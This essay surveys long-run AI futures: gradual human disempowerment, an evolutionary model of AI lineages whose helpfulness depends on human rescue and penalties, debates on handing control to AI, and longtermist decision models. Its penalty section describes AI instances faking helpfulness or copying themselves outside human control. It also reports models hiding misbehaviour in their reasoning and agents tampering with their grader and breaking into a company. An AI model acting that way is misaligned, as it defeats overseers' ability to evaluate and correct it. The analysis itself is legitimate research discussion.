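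For people to be living in a reserve or shelters in 2500, the AI would have to protect them for centuries. Providing food and energy would take very little of its resources, and the methods that Finnveden and colleagues propose for keeping an AI's aims stable could preserve a slight concern for humans as effectively as any other aim. But people would have no way to resist if that concern faded, and even a small yearly chance of it fading would add up over the centuries. A protected population could also dwindle if its birth rate stayed below replacement.

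## A model of humans and AI evolving together

Humans could lose their influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they cannot function without people. If AI could do people's work better, that reason would disappear.

### When institutions stop needing people

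Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending equals about 70% of it. People earn money by working, and companies make what those people will buy. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of public schooling and political rights to this need. Ideas need people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

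AI could weaken all of these links. If machines did the work, households would lose spending power unless they owned capital or governments redistributed income. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. AI systems could sustain a harmful ideology among themselves after it had ruined its human followers. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier.

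Decisions can pass from humans to AI without anyone planning it, because a company that waits for a human to approve every decision loses business to one that doesn't. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) make the same argument about competition. They expect the transfer to be irreversible because AI capabilities grow so much faster than human ones.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of decisions shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and links between tribes are in some ways livelier than before, although the surrounding states leave them little power. In absolute disempowerment, AI industries outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and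 colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this sort, including theirs, for leaving out mechanisms. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes one. In it, governments keep responding to visible crises, neglect slower problems and delegate more to AI, until too few people have the skills to take back decisions. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with safeguards. Those figures come from equations and chosen inputs, not data from real governments.

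### A population of AI systems

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens if AI depends on people. It starts from Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would probably treat us kindly because their existence depends on ours.

The model contains competing lineages of AI systems. A lineage might be a model family or all the systems trained with one recipe. Its members are "instances", each defined as the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. At that rate, 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation. Lineages that bring in more money, chips and attention produce more instances and become more common, whether or not any system has the goal of multiplying.

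In each generation, an instance is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, such as public health, while a self-directed instance spends everything on producing more instances. "Aligned" here refers to what a system does, not to its aims. Each lineage has a characteristic share of aligned behaviour, f, which it passes to the next generation.

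Helping people takes resources, but if healthier and richer people can support more AI, they can also support lineages that did nothing for them. A helpful lineage would therefore lose ground unless it received something that its rivals did not. In Lo and Zhao's model, this advantage comes from shared failures. Copies of an AI model run on the same software and often in the same data centres, so one flaw, power shortage or shutdown can stop all of them at once. Humans then decide what to restore, and they may favour systems that have helped them, so helping acts as insurance against these failures.

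### A worked example

As an example that is not from the paper, suppose that 10% of generations bring a failure and the rest are normal. In a normal generation, aligned instances double and self-directed ones triple. After a failure, humans restore all the aligned instances and none of the self-directed ones, so the number of aligned instances stays the same and the self-directed ones die out. If a fraction f of a lineage's instances are aligned, the lineage grows by a factor of 2f + 3(1 − f), or 3 − f, in a normal generation and by a factor of f after a failure.

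A fully self-directed lineage has the highest average growth, at 2.7-fold per generation, compared with 1.9-fold for a fully aligned one. But it dies out at the first failure, and it has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 generations without one. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of its growth factor:

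G(f) = 0.9 log(3 − f) + 0.1 log f

G reaches its maximum where a small increase in f costs as much in normal generations as it gains after failures:

0.9 / (3 − f) = 0.1 / f, so f = 0.3

Selection therefore favours a lineage that helps humans 30% of the time. After 100 generations, it would typically be about 3 million times as large as a fully aligned lineage that started at the same size. This can happen even if no AI system in the example understands insurance or cares about people.

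The result changes quickly if self-directed instances can recover without having helped. In the first rows of the table, they restore some of their population on their own. In the last rows, humans misjudge which instances to rescue.

| Change to the example | Best aligned share for the lineage |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Self-directed AI restores 10% of its number | 20% |
| Self-directed AI restores 20% | 7.5% |
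| Self-directed AI restores 25% or more | 0% |
| Humans rescue 90% of aligned and 10% of self-directed instances | 19% |
| Humans rescue 80% of aligned and 20% of self-directed instances | 0% |

Rescuers who are right four times out of five sound fairly competent, yet in this example they give AI no incentive to help anyone.

Lo and Zhao derive a general formula for the case in which humans help only after failures. Let p be the chance of a failure, c the share of its resources that an aligned instance gives up, and s the chance that humans treat an instance correctly, rescuing it if it is aligned and leaving it if it is self-directed. Let a be the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity to restore it. The best share is

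f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1)

with any negative result counting as zero and anything above one as one. The formula applies only if s is above one half. When humans help at random, helping them never pays.

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, no alignment survives once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can restore it, however carefully humans choose. (In the worked example, the formula would put the limit at a third instead of a quarter, because Lo and Zhao let aligned instances add their own recovery to the human help.)

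Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect than rescue. If humans give aligned instances enough extra money or computing power to make up for what they lose by helping, selection favours full alignment. In the example, the reward would have to be one extra copy per generation for each aligned instance and nothing for self-directed ones.

### How AI could stop needing help

A lineage might instead protect itself with backups and spare hardware. In the example, helping humans uses a third of an instance's resources and saves one instance after a failure. If using that third for self-protection would save more than one, selection switches entirely to self-reliance. Lo and Zhao find that a slight improvement in backup technology can take the aligned share from its full value to zero, with no mixture in between.

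Human help could also become too small per AI instance to matter. If people can restore only a fixed amount of computing power after each failure, each instance gets less help as the AI population grows. A population that can grow without human help will eventually reach a size at which helping humans no longer benefits the AIs, even if technology and human judgement stay the same. If the population needs human help to grow, failures keep shrinking it. In one simulation of this second case, alignment disappeared during long periods without a failure and returned after each failure.

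Lo and Zhao then consider whether people would keep choosing carefully. Evaluating AI behaviour takes effort, but everyone may benefit from better-behaved AI. If everyone benefits equally, people who make the effort do worse than those who don't, and careful choosing dies out. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, careful choosing can survive, but only if enough people already do it, because a few careful people have no effect on how AI evolves.

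This is the least realistic part of the model. Lo and Zhao treat careful choosing as an inherited trait that becomes more or less common through births. Real inspectors would more likely be salaried officials, who can be paid from taxes whether or not every taxpayer wants to contribute. The free-riding problem could still arise between countries, since each might leave the others to pay for inspection.

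### Punishing AI that does not help

People now decide which AI systems to deploy and copy, so they could hold back the ones that do not help. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces the number of copies an instance can make. In their model, a self-directed instance can avoid the penalty by spending resources either to look helpful or to copy itself outside human control.

The table shows growth relative to that of an unpunished self-directed instance. Helping uses 10% of an instance's resources, looking helpful uses 15% and escaping uses 20%. Inspectors misjudge 10% of cases.

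| Penalty | Self-directed | Truly helpful | Looks helpful | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Truly helpful AI does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty is too small to be worth avoiding, while a stronger one does so much harm to helpful systems misjudged by inspectors that faking helpfulness becomes a better strategy. If inspectors make enough mistakes, no penalty will make truly helpful AI do best.

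Lo and Zhao point to real cases of evasion. When researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it under strong pressure. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases show that AI systems can learn to get around an evaluation, but not the relative costs of faking and helping, which determine the result in the model.

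Control might also weaken because AI works well. To punish AI, people must be able to manage without it for a while, and that ability is hard to maintain if AI rarely fails. In one example, people who keep this ability have 30% fewer children, and penalties work only if at least 40% of people keep it. Selection maintains that level only if the chance of a serious AI failure is at least 12% per human generation. If AI were more reliable than that, people would become too dependent on it to control it, without deciding to give up control.

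Suppose control succeeds for a time and then ends. If humans afterwards help all AI systems equally, helpful lineages decline fast. If helping reduces an AI instance's rate of replication by 5% per AI generation, and there are 50 AI generations per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 8% of its earlier value in one human generation. Aligned instances that initially outnumbered self-directed ones by a thousand to one would be in the minority after three human generations.

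If humans still favour helpful systems, the decline can take much longer. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases in which control had left AI mostly aligned. During the first human generation afterwards, the aligned share averaged at least 87% in each case. In the long run it fell to 48%, 38% and 20%, but it typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,300 years, to get close to those levels. People in 2500 could therefore find AI mostly helpful while selection was still slowly making it less so, and several good centuries would not show that the arrangement was stable.

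### How much help humans need

Selection settles on the share of helpful behaviour that is best for an AI lineage, which may be too little for people. Lo and Zhao write the growth of the human population over one generation as

growth = g + E × [f × b − (1 − f) × d]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. E measures people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. If exposure can rise without limit, the human population keeps growing only if f is greater than d/(b + d). When benefit and harm are equally large, more than half of AI activity has to be aligned. If 30% is aligned, as in the worked example, aligned activity has to do more than 2.3 times as much good as self-directed activity does harm.

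While AI is rare, people can thrive even if f is too low to sustain them once AI outnumbers them. After that point, AI that grows faster than people, even without their help, can drive the human population towards zero even though a minority of its activity still helps people.

The outcome is different if AI cannot restore itself at all and depends completely on people for repairs. As people become fewer, they repair less, so each failure destroys more of the AI population. Exposure then falls, and the human population recovers. In one simulation, the two populations rose and fell in turn, even though the aligned share stayed at 20%, well below the 32% that humans needed.

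Between these two cases, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated AI that can partly restore itself, with humans who can give it more help as their population grows. A larger human population makes helping humans more worthwhile for AI, and that help lets the population grow further. When the population shrinks, the reverse happens. They ran 1,000 random sequences of failures from identical starting conditions, and in 52% of them the aligned share passed the level humans needed within ten human generations, after which human growth was secure. Even a forecaster who knew every number in the model could therefore have done little better than toss a coin. In one run that ended well for humans, five AI failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for the human population to grow. In a run that ended badly, there was only one early failure, AI multiplied too soon,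 and the human population declined towards zero.

### Weak points in the model

The equation for human growth is what economists call a reduced form. In it, self-directed AI lowers human population growth, but this effect isn't derived from how people get food, jobs or children. Kulveit and colleagues suggest competition for land and energy as a possible cause, but the model includes neither resource, and both populations can grow in it without limit. The value of d could be large or tiny, and it could be close to zero if AI ignores people and resources are plentiful.

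Lo and Zhao also assume that g is positive, so humans would multiply if AI disappeared. World fertility is close to replacement and may already be below it. If g were negative, the human population would not recover after a collapse of AI, and AI's dependence on people would no longer protect them.

Even with a positive g, the result that the human population "never declines to zero" doesn't guarantee that real humans would survive. The simulated populations are continuous quantities that can shrink to any fraction and recover, but a real population that fell to a few hundred people might not recover.

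No one has measured the main inputs. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of a failure that wipes out every AI instance except those that someone restores. To see how much the inputs matter, they drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, with AI unable to restore itself and no rewards in normal times. The share of aligned AI was high enough to meet human needs in 2.4% of the combinations. Rewards equal to 20% of an instance's normal output raised that figure to 36.4%, while more favourable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and human needs raised it from 2.4% to 99.7%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not chances of survival. They suggest that ordinary rewards for helpful AI could matter more than the choice of what to rescue after a disaster.

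The hedge also requires copies of a lineage to behave differently from one another. If they all did the same thing in each generation, a lineage could not be 30% helpful, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. In the worked example, full alignment would win at first, but self-directed AI could overtake it by restoring only about 3% of its number, compared with 25% when copies act independently. Copies of one model often respond alike, and groups of AI agents can coordinate, so assuming they act independently may be too optimistic.

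Selection also acts through companies, which restore the systems that earn money. Those may be the systems that help people, as long as people are the customers. Kulveit and colleagues' worry about household spending then becomes a worry about which systems companies restore, because they would choose whatever served the richest buyers, and those buyers could include other machines.

### Living well without influence

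In Lo and Zhao's model, AI keeps helping people only because people influence which AI systems multiply. Some writers think humans could do without that influence if they built AI that wanted to look after them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander distinguishes this view, "handoverism", from successionism, whose supporters would let AI replace humans. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests well.

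Alexander regards the state as a service provider that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. We would let robots collect rubbish if they did it better than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He also argues that human rulers will become more dangerous, because would-be tyrants now need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate, and AI could replace both. Kulveit and colleagues start from the same premise and conclude that people should protect their influence, whereas Alexander concludes that it may be safer not to rely on the goodwill of whichever humans control the AI.

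In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) replied in November that such a future would preserve much less of human life than its supporters imagine. People would live comfortably but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Teslo asks what democracy would mean there, at what point most of humanity would have consented to such a future, and how people could remain useful to one another. In Alexander's strongest version, a godlike AI would arrange the world once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, but Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that.

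Dario Amodei of Anthropic also rejected the idea, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*. Amodei argues that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same applies to government by AI, but he has no such objection to AI that drives a car or designs a drug.

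Part of this dispute is about values, which no forecast can settle. Someone who wants health, freedom in private life and interesting company might lose little under a good AI government, while someone who wants a say in how society develops would lose it by definition. But both sides also need to know whether a good AI government would stay good, and that depends partly on selection. If several AI powers competed, a power that spent resources on people would be at a disadvantage unless it got something in return, and people without influence would have little to offer. A single AI government that suppressed all rivals could escape this pressure if it could keep its values stable by the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe. Its subjects would then depend entirely on its initial values, with no way to correct a mistake.

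People might also end up under AI rule without choosing it. Dean Ball warns in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not the company's, that competition between companies could push human owners and managers out of decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue the same. Ball thinks people might benefit enormously if the machines valued them highly, or might become less and less relevant.

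Mowshowitz agrees that handing over control is a bad plan but knows of no stable alternative except not building superintelligence. He considers a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in charge by using aligned AI to monitor other AI systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His proposal would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

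## How long do the effects of an action last?

People who try to keep AI under human control usually hope that their work will still matter long after they die. Longtermists go further and hold that, in most of the important choices people now face, which option is right depends mainly on the options' possible effects on the far future. Earth could support complex life for about another 500 million years, and far more people could live if humans settle other stars.

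One objection is that nobody can foresee effects so far ahead. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no rational person would base a choice on forecasts of more than a few centuries. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), adds that it is hard to find anyone who successfully predicted the effects of their own actions even centuries ahead. He builds two models to examine whether the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it shrinks.

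### Differences that last until something cancels them

Tarsney considers actions meant to put the world in a better state and keep it there. The effect of such an action lasts only as long as the world stays in the better state and would have been in the worse state without the action. For example, the effect of a new constitution ends if the next government abolishes it, and the effect of a reform ends after ten years if the reform would have passed by then anyway.

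In his example, a foundation has $1 million to spend. It could pay for public health programmes in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. It could instead pay for research to prevent pandemics that might end civilisation. The research adds a small amount, p, to the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in the year 3022. After that date, unforeseeable events can cancel the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. If humans had already died out, another intelligent species might evolve or arrive from space, so that a civilisation would exist either way.

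If cancelling events occur at a constant yearly rate r, the chance that a difference survives for t years is

P(survives t years) = e^(−rt)

For small values of r, this is almost the same as compounding a constant hazard rate.

| Yearly rate r | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% |
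| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

A difference made today is therefore about 90 times as likely to last 500 years if r is 0.1% as if r is 1%. The table applies Tarsney's formula to a period his own models do not cover, since they start in 3022. In his models, anything that happens before then affects p.

His example also concerns the survival of some intelligent civilisation, not of humans, so a civilisation of AI successors could meet his definition.

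### A civilisation on Earth or among the stars

Tarsney chooses a very cautious value for p. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by at least one percentage point. A grant of $1 million pays ten people for a year, which is about two trillionths of humanity's working time over those 1,000 years. Two trillionths of one percentage point gives p = 2 × 10^(−14), or 1 in 50 trillion.

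In the steady-state version, civilisation stays on Earth and produces v = 6 billion years of healthy life every year. If we ignore the distant date at which Earth becomes uninhabitable, the expected benefit of the research is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = p × v / r

Here p × v is 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year the difference lasts. To match the 10,000 years of healthy life from the health programmes, the difference would have to last 83 million years on average.

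In the expanding version, settlers leave Earth in 3022 and travel outwards in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. If n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t and w is the yearly value of life around each one, the expected benefit is

p × ∫ (v + w × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

The number of stars within reach grows roughly with the cube of time, so a difference that lasts ten times as long can affect a thousand times as many stars. Over part of the range, cutting the decay rate r to a tenth multiplies the benefit by 10,000, because the difference reaches a thousand times as many stars and lasts ten times as long. At r = 0.01% the research is worth 3.3 times as much as the health programmes, and at 0.001% it is worth about 33,000 times as much. But exponential decay eventually overtakes this growth, so even at 0.001%, 99% of the benefit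 comes within about a million years.

| Version | Research wins if r is below | Average time the difference must last |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only, cautious inputs | 0.0000012% a year | 83 million years |
| Earth only, less cautious inputs | 0.6% a year | About 170 years |
| Expansion into space, cautious inputs | 0.0135% a year | About 7,400 years |

The less cautious inputs are a p of 1 in 10 billion and a civilisation that produces 100 times as much healthy life each year. Together they raise the threshold 500,000-fold, so the result depends heavily on these inputs as well as on r.

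### What anyone knows about r

Tarsney doesn't estimate r. He is fairly confident that it is below 1% a year for the survival of civilisation, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values so low that a cancelling event would be unlikely even in 100 trillion years. The rate is hard to estimate partly because plausible estimates of how often alien civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

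The evidence about laws is better. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tracks more than 800 US state policies that voters have narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900. Narrowly passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. If the initial difference was close to 100 points and decayed at a constant rate to 40 points after a century, r would be about 0.9% a year. But if the difference was already near 40 points after 20 years, most of the decay came early, and a constant r would describe it poorly.

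Sometimes the difference disappears because the losing side tries again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines local votes on preserving land. On average, places that narrowly rejected a measure later passed about 0.28 more such measures than places that narrowly approved one. If a town would have approved the next measure anyway, a campaigner who won the first vote only made the change happen sooner.

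These studies show that ordinary political decisions can matter for decades. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in laws passed by Congress and state legislatures and in referendums in other countries. But his estimates reach only 100 years ahead, about a fifth of the time to 2500.

When r is uncertain, we should average the chances of survival under each possible rate, not the rates themselves. Suppose r is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1% a year. A difference would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years at the higher rate and a 61% chance at the lower one, which average to 31%. Using the average rate, 0.55%, would give only 6%. The lower rate matters more over long periods because it accounts for almost all the cases in which the difference survives.

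### How transformative AI could change r

Tarsney keeps r constant, but transformative AI could raise it for a while and then lower it. Much of what people do now depends on institutions that AI might replace. For example, a labour law matters little if nobody works, and a treaty may not outlast the states that signed it. If AI transformed economies and governments within two decades, it could cancel many earlier differences at once. Afterwards, AI-run institutions like those Finnveden and colleagues describe could keep r very low.

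When the rate changes, the chance that a difference lasts depends on the sum of the yearly rates. If r is 5% a year from 2026 to 2046 and 0.01% a year after that, a difference made in 2026 has a 35% chance of lasting until 2500, compared with 0.9% if r were 1% throughout. A short upheaval can therefore reduce the chance less than a moderate risk that never ends. But if r were 20% a year during the upheaval, the chance would be less than 2%.

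The timing of an action then matters a great deal. In the example with a 5% rate, a difference made in 2045 has a 91% chance of lasting until 2500, and one made in 2050 has a 96% chance. But by 2050 it may be almost impossible to change anything. Suppose a campaign to change a constitution has a 10% chance of success in 2026, 5% in 2045 and 0.5% in 2050. Its chance of making a difference that lasts until 2500 is 3.5% in 2026, 4.5% in 2045 and 0.5% in 2050.

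With these invented numbers, the best time to act is just before institutions settle. In practice, nobody would know exactly when that was, and campaigners who waited slightly too long would lose most of their influence. Tarsney similarly notes that if we knew which features of society were about to become fixed, we could try to influence them while they could still be changed.

Waiting to spend money is a worse idea for people trying to prevent extinction, because money spent later cannot prevent an earlier catastrophe. Tarsney also expects the effects of changing whether civilisation survives to last longer than those of reforming institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo such reforms or make them without our help. Yet preventing a deadly pandemic in 2030 would have little effect on whether humans exist in 2500 if misaligned AI killed everyone in 2040.

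### If the danger never passes

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that if humanity stays in great danger, reducing the danger now is worth much less than people who believe in the danger suppose. They often conclude that reducing it is astronomically important.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, R. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/R. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × R, so its value is

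f × R × (v / R) = f × v

When the risk is higher, the action prevents more danger but there is less of the future left to save, and these two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's entire risk would be worth only one century of human life. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%.

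The same arithmetic applies to human survival over five centuries. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humans have a 32.8% chance of surviving that long. Cutting the first century's risk to 18% raises the chance to only 33.6%. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after the first century, the same cut would raise the chance from 79.7% to 81.7%.

Longtermists can reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing risk enormously valuable, provided that the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table gives his values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period. The values are measured in centuries of human life at its present value.

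| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

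He doubts several reasons for expecting the risk to fall soon. Settlements in space would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a superintelligence that already controlled Earth. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction usually blame new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a machine that deflects asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it.

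Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. In an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he also criticises only arguments that do not rely on AI. His objection is therefore much weaker if stable AI-run institutions are likely within a century or two. However, humans would benefit only if those institutions also kept them alive.

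### When nobody can tell which action is better

Tarsney assumes that pandemic research makes survival at least slightly more likely. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves examines cases where we may not even know whether an action does more good than harm.

Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That can change whom they meet and which children they conceive, and those children will affect others in turn. The good and bad effects of such chance changes rarely cancel out exactly. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will be about 80 away from zero on average. If helping the old lady is directly worth 1, the unforeseen effects will probably matter far more.

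Greaves argues that this need not affect the decision. Helping her might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might not helping her, and we have no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities therefore don't affect the difference in expected value between the two actions, even though one will probably turn out much better than the other.

Her more serious problem arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Bednets save children from malaria, but they also affect the size of future populations, and that effect could outweigh the direct benefit. People disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Pandemic research could raise a similar problem, since knowledge of dangerous pathogens might help people stop them or make them. If we cannot tell whether p is positive or negative, a low r doesn't help, because it makes harm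 last as long as benefit.

Greaves considers the reply that a rational person should settle on the best probabilities available and choose the action with the highest expected value. She thinks this may be right, but also explores letting people hold a range of probabilities when the evidence does not support one over the others. If some probabilities in that range favour the research and others favour the health programmes, the most permissive rule she considers would allow either choice.

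This uncertainty doesn't automatically favour helping people now. Greaves's main example is a health programme in poor countries, the kind of short-term option that Tarsney compares with pandemic research. Anyone who rejects the research because its distant effects are unclear has to explain why the distant effects of bednets matter less.

### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Tarsney concludes that the long-term option probably has the higher expected value, but he is uneasy about the reason. Because he doesn't know which version of his model is right, he gives some weight to each. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilisation expands into space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is no more than one in a million a year. With his other cautious inputs, the research then has at least 47 times the expected value of the health programmes.

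The result is far more extreme if it includes the even less likely possibility that settlers use the energy of stars to run simulated minds, with the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives around each star. If this has a 1 in a million chance given expansion, the research is worth more than 150 billion times as much as the health programmes. Nearly all of that value comes from assumptions that together have a 1 in a trillion chance of being right. Even if they are right, the grant has only a 1 in 50 trillion chance of making a difference.

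Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances of vast outcomes decide what to do. One remedy is to ignore outcomes below some probability, much as the rules for the New Mexico waste repository let officials ignore very unlikely events. But philosophers have not agreed on a threshold or how to apply one.

A threshold can also give strange results when people divide a large project into small parts. Tarsney's p is tiny partly because $1 million is a tiny share of the effort that humanity could make. If every donor ignored a contribution that small, nobody would contribute to a project that might raise humanity's chance of survival by a percentage point. But this defence doesn't help with the assumptions about space and r, because if they are wrong, they are wrong for every donor.

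People who think that expansion into space and a very low r are likely do not need to rely on such extreme odds. People who care only about the next 500 years do not need to either, but their choice depends more on p. Suppose we start Tarsney's steady-state model today and stop it after 500 years. With his cautious p, the research produces at most 0.06 years of healthy life, far less than the 10,000 from the health programmes. With p at 1 in 10 million, a more optimistic figure he also mentions, it produces about 60,000 years if r is 1% and 236,000 if r is 0.1%.

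## Animal advocates disagree about what to plan for

Campaigners for farmed animals also have to choose between pressing farms for better conditions now and preparing for a food system that AI may transform within a few decades. Many expect AI to perfect cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells instead of raising and killing animals. In March 2026, campaigners argued in public about how much else would change along with it.

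In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Michael Dickens (2026) complains that advocates expect AI to speed up research while laws, lobbies and farms stay as they are. Manifund, which funds animal welfare projects, likewise says grants in this field rest on the assumption that the world in ten years will look mostly like today's.

### The plans Dickens criticised

Dickens took his examples from three posts by other advocates. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* lists what would have to happen before cultivated meat could replace animal farming. Scientists would have to solve the remaining technical problems, and manufacturers would have to build an industry almost from nothing. To make 0.3% of the meat the world is likely to produce in 2030, they would need 11 to 44 times the pharmaceutical industry's current capacity for growing cells. Regulators would then have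 to approve the products, politicians would have to lift bans, and consumers would have to want the meat.

The author uses invented probabilities to show how these steps multiply: 95% for the science, 85% for affordable manufacturing, 50% for faster regulators, 40% for political opposition easing and 70% for consumer acceptance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 11%. One reader objected that governments may pass and repeal bans several times before settling on a policy, so politics should not be treated as a single event.

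The author sees no obvious way for AGI to remove the bans, because farm lobbies are behind most of them. Mortazavi (2026) also finds, in the law review article *Meat Is Dead*, that the American bans are motivated mainly by economic protectionism, but also by deeper cultural anxieties. The post uses "AGI" to mean systems that range from competent to about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. The author acknowledges that most of the conclusions fail if superintelligence arrives soon after AGI.

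*TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* (2026) gives a better than 20% chance that transformative AI will show how to make cheap, tasty and convenient cultivated meat within about 15 years. Campaigners would still have to deal with bans and religious objections, so the author wants the movement to save money and train people for that moment. One copy of the post ends with an unexplained line calling it propaganda and asking readers not to cite it as evidence. The line identifies no error, so it gives no reason to ignore the argument.

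The third post, *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals* (Xia and Taylor, 2026), offered over $300,000 for projects such as training charity staff to use AI and studying whether AI could make it possible to farm new species.

### Two futures and no middle

Dickens thinks only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows, either because it hits a natural limit or because people decide to stop. In the other, superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds and probes that copy themselves as they spread through space. He considers it implausible that transformative AI will arrive and factory farming will continue.

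His main reason is that AGI would replace human judgement as well as speed up research. A movement would not need trained campaigners if AI campaigned better than they did. He sees no reason to expect the politics of 2026 to survive if nearly everyone is unemployed. He also estimates that superhuman AI working 100 times faster than people could make 500 years of technological progress in about five.

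The cultivated-meat post's author explained that assuming existing institutions will persist allows more practical analysis. Dickens replied that predicting no change is still a prediction. Regulators made the same assumption for the nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, but they needed a test that both sides could apply. Advocates deciding where to spend money need to know which future is likely.

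He does not claim to know what advocates should do after AGI. It would be better than people at strategy, and anyone who could predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves could beat him. But Dickens thinks some things are predictable:

- AGI will speed up almost all kinds of work;
- it will determine the shape of the future, either by taking control or because humans rely on it for most of their work;
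- on the present course, superintelligence will soon follow;
- if that superintelligence is misaligned, it will wipe out all life on Earth.

The first of these follows almost directly from the definition of AGI, but the last is far from settled. Greenblatt, for example, gives only a 25% chance of human extinction after a takeover by misaligned AI.

Dickens advises advocates to prepare for a future that humans do not control. He wants them to study whether aligned AI would treat animals well, whether that depends on how the AI is aligned, and how AI could come to care about more kinds of beings. If they need a concrete scenario, he suggests assuming that the first superintelligence becomes a world government and follows a written constitution. They could then ignore lobbies and examine the constitution. He considers this scenario unlikely, but more likely than institutions staying the same.

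### Replies and concessions

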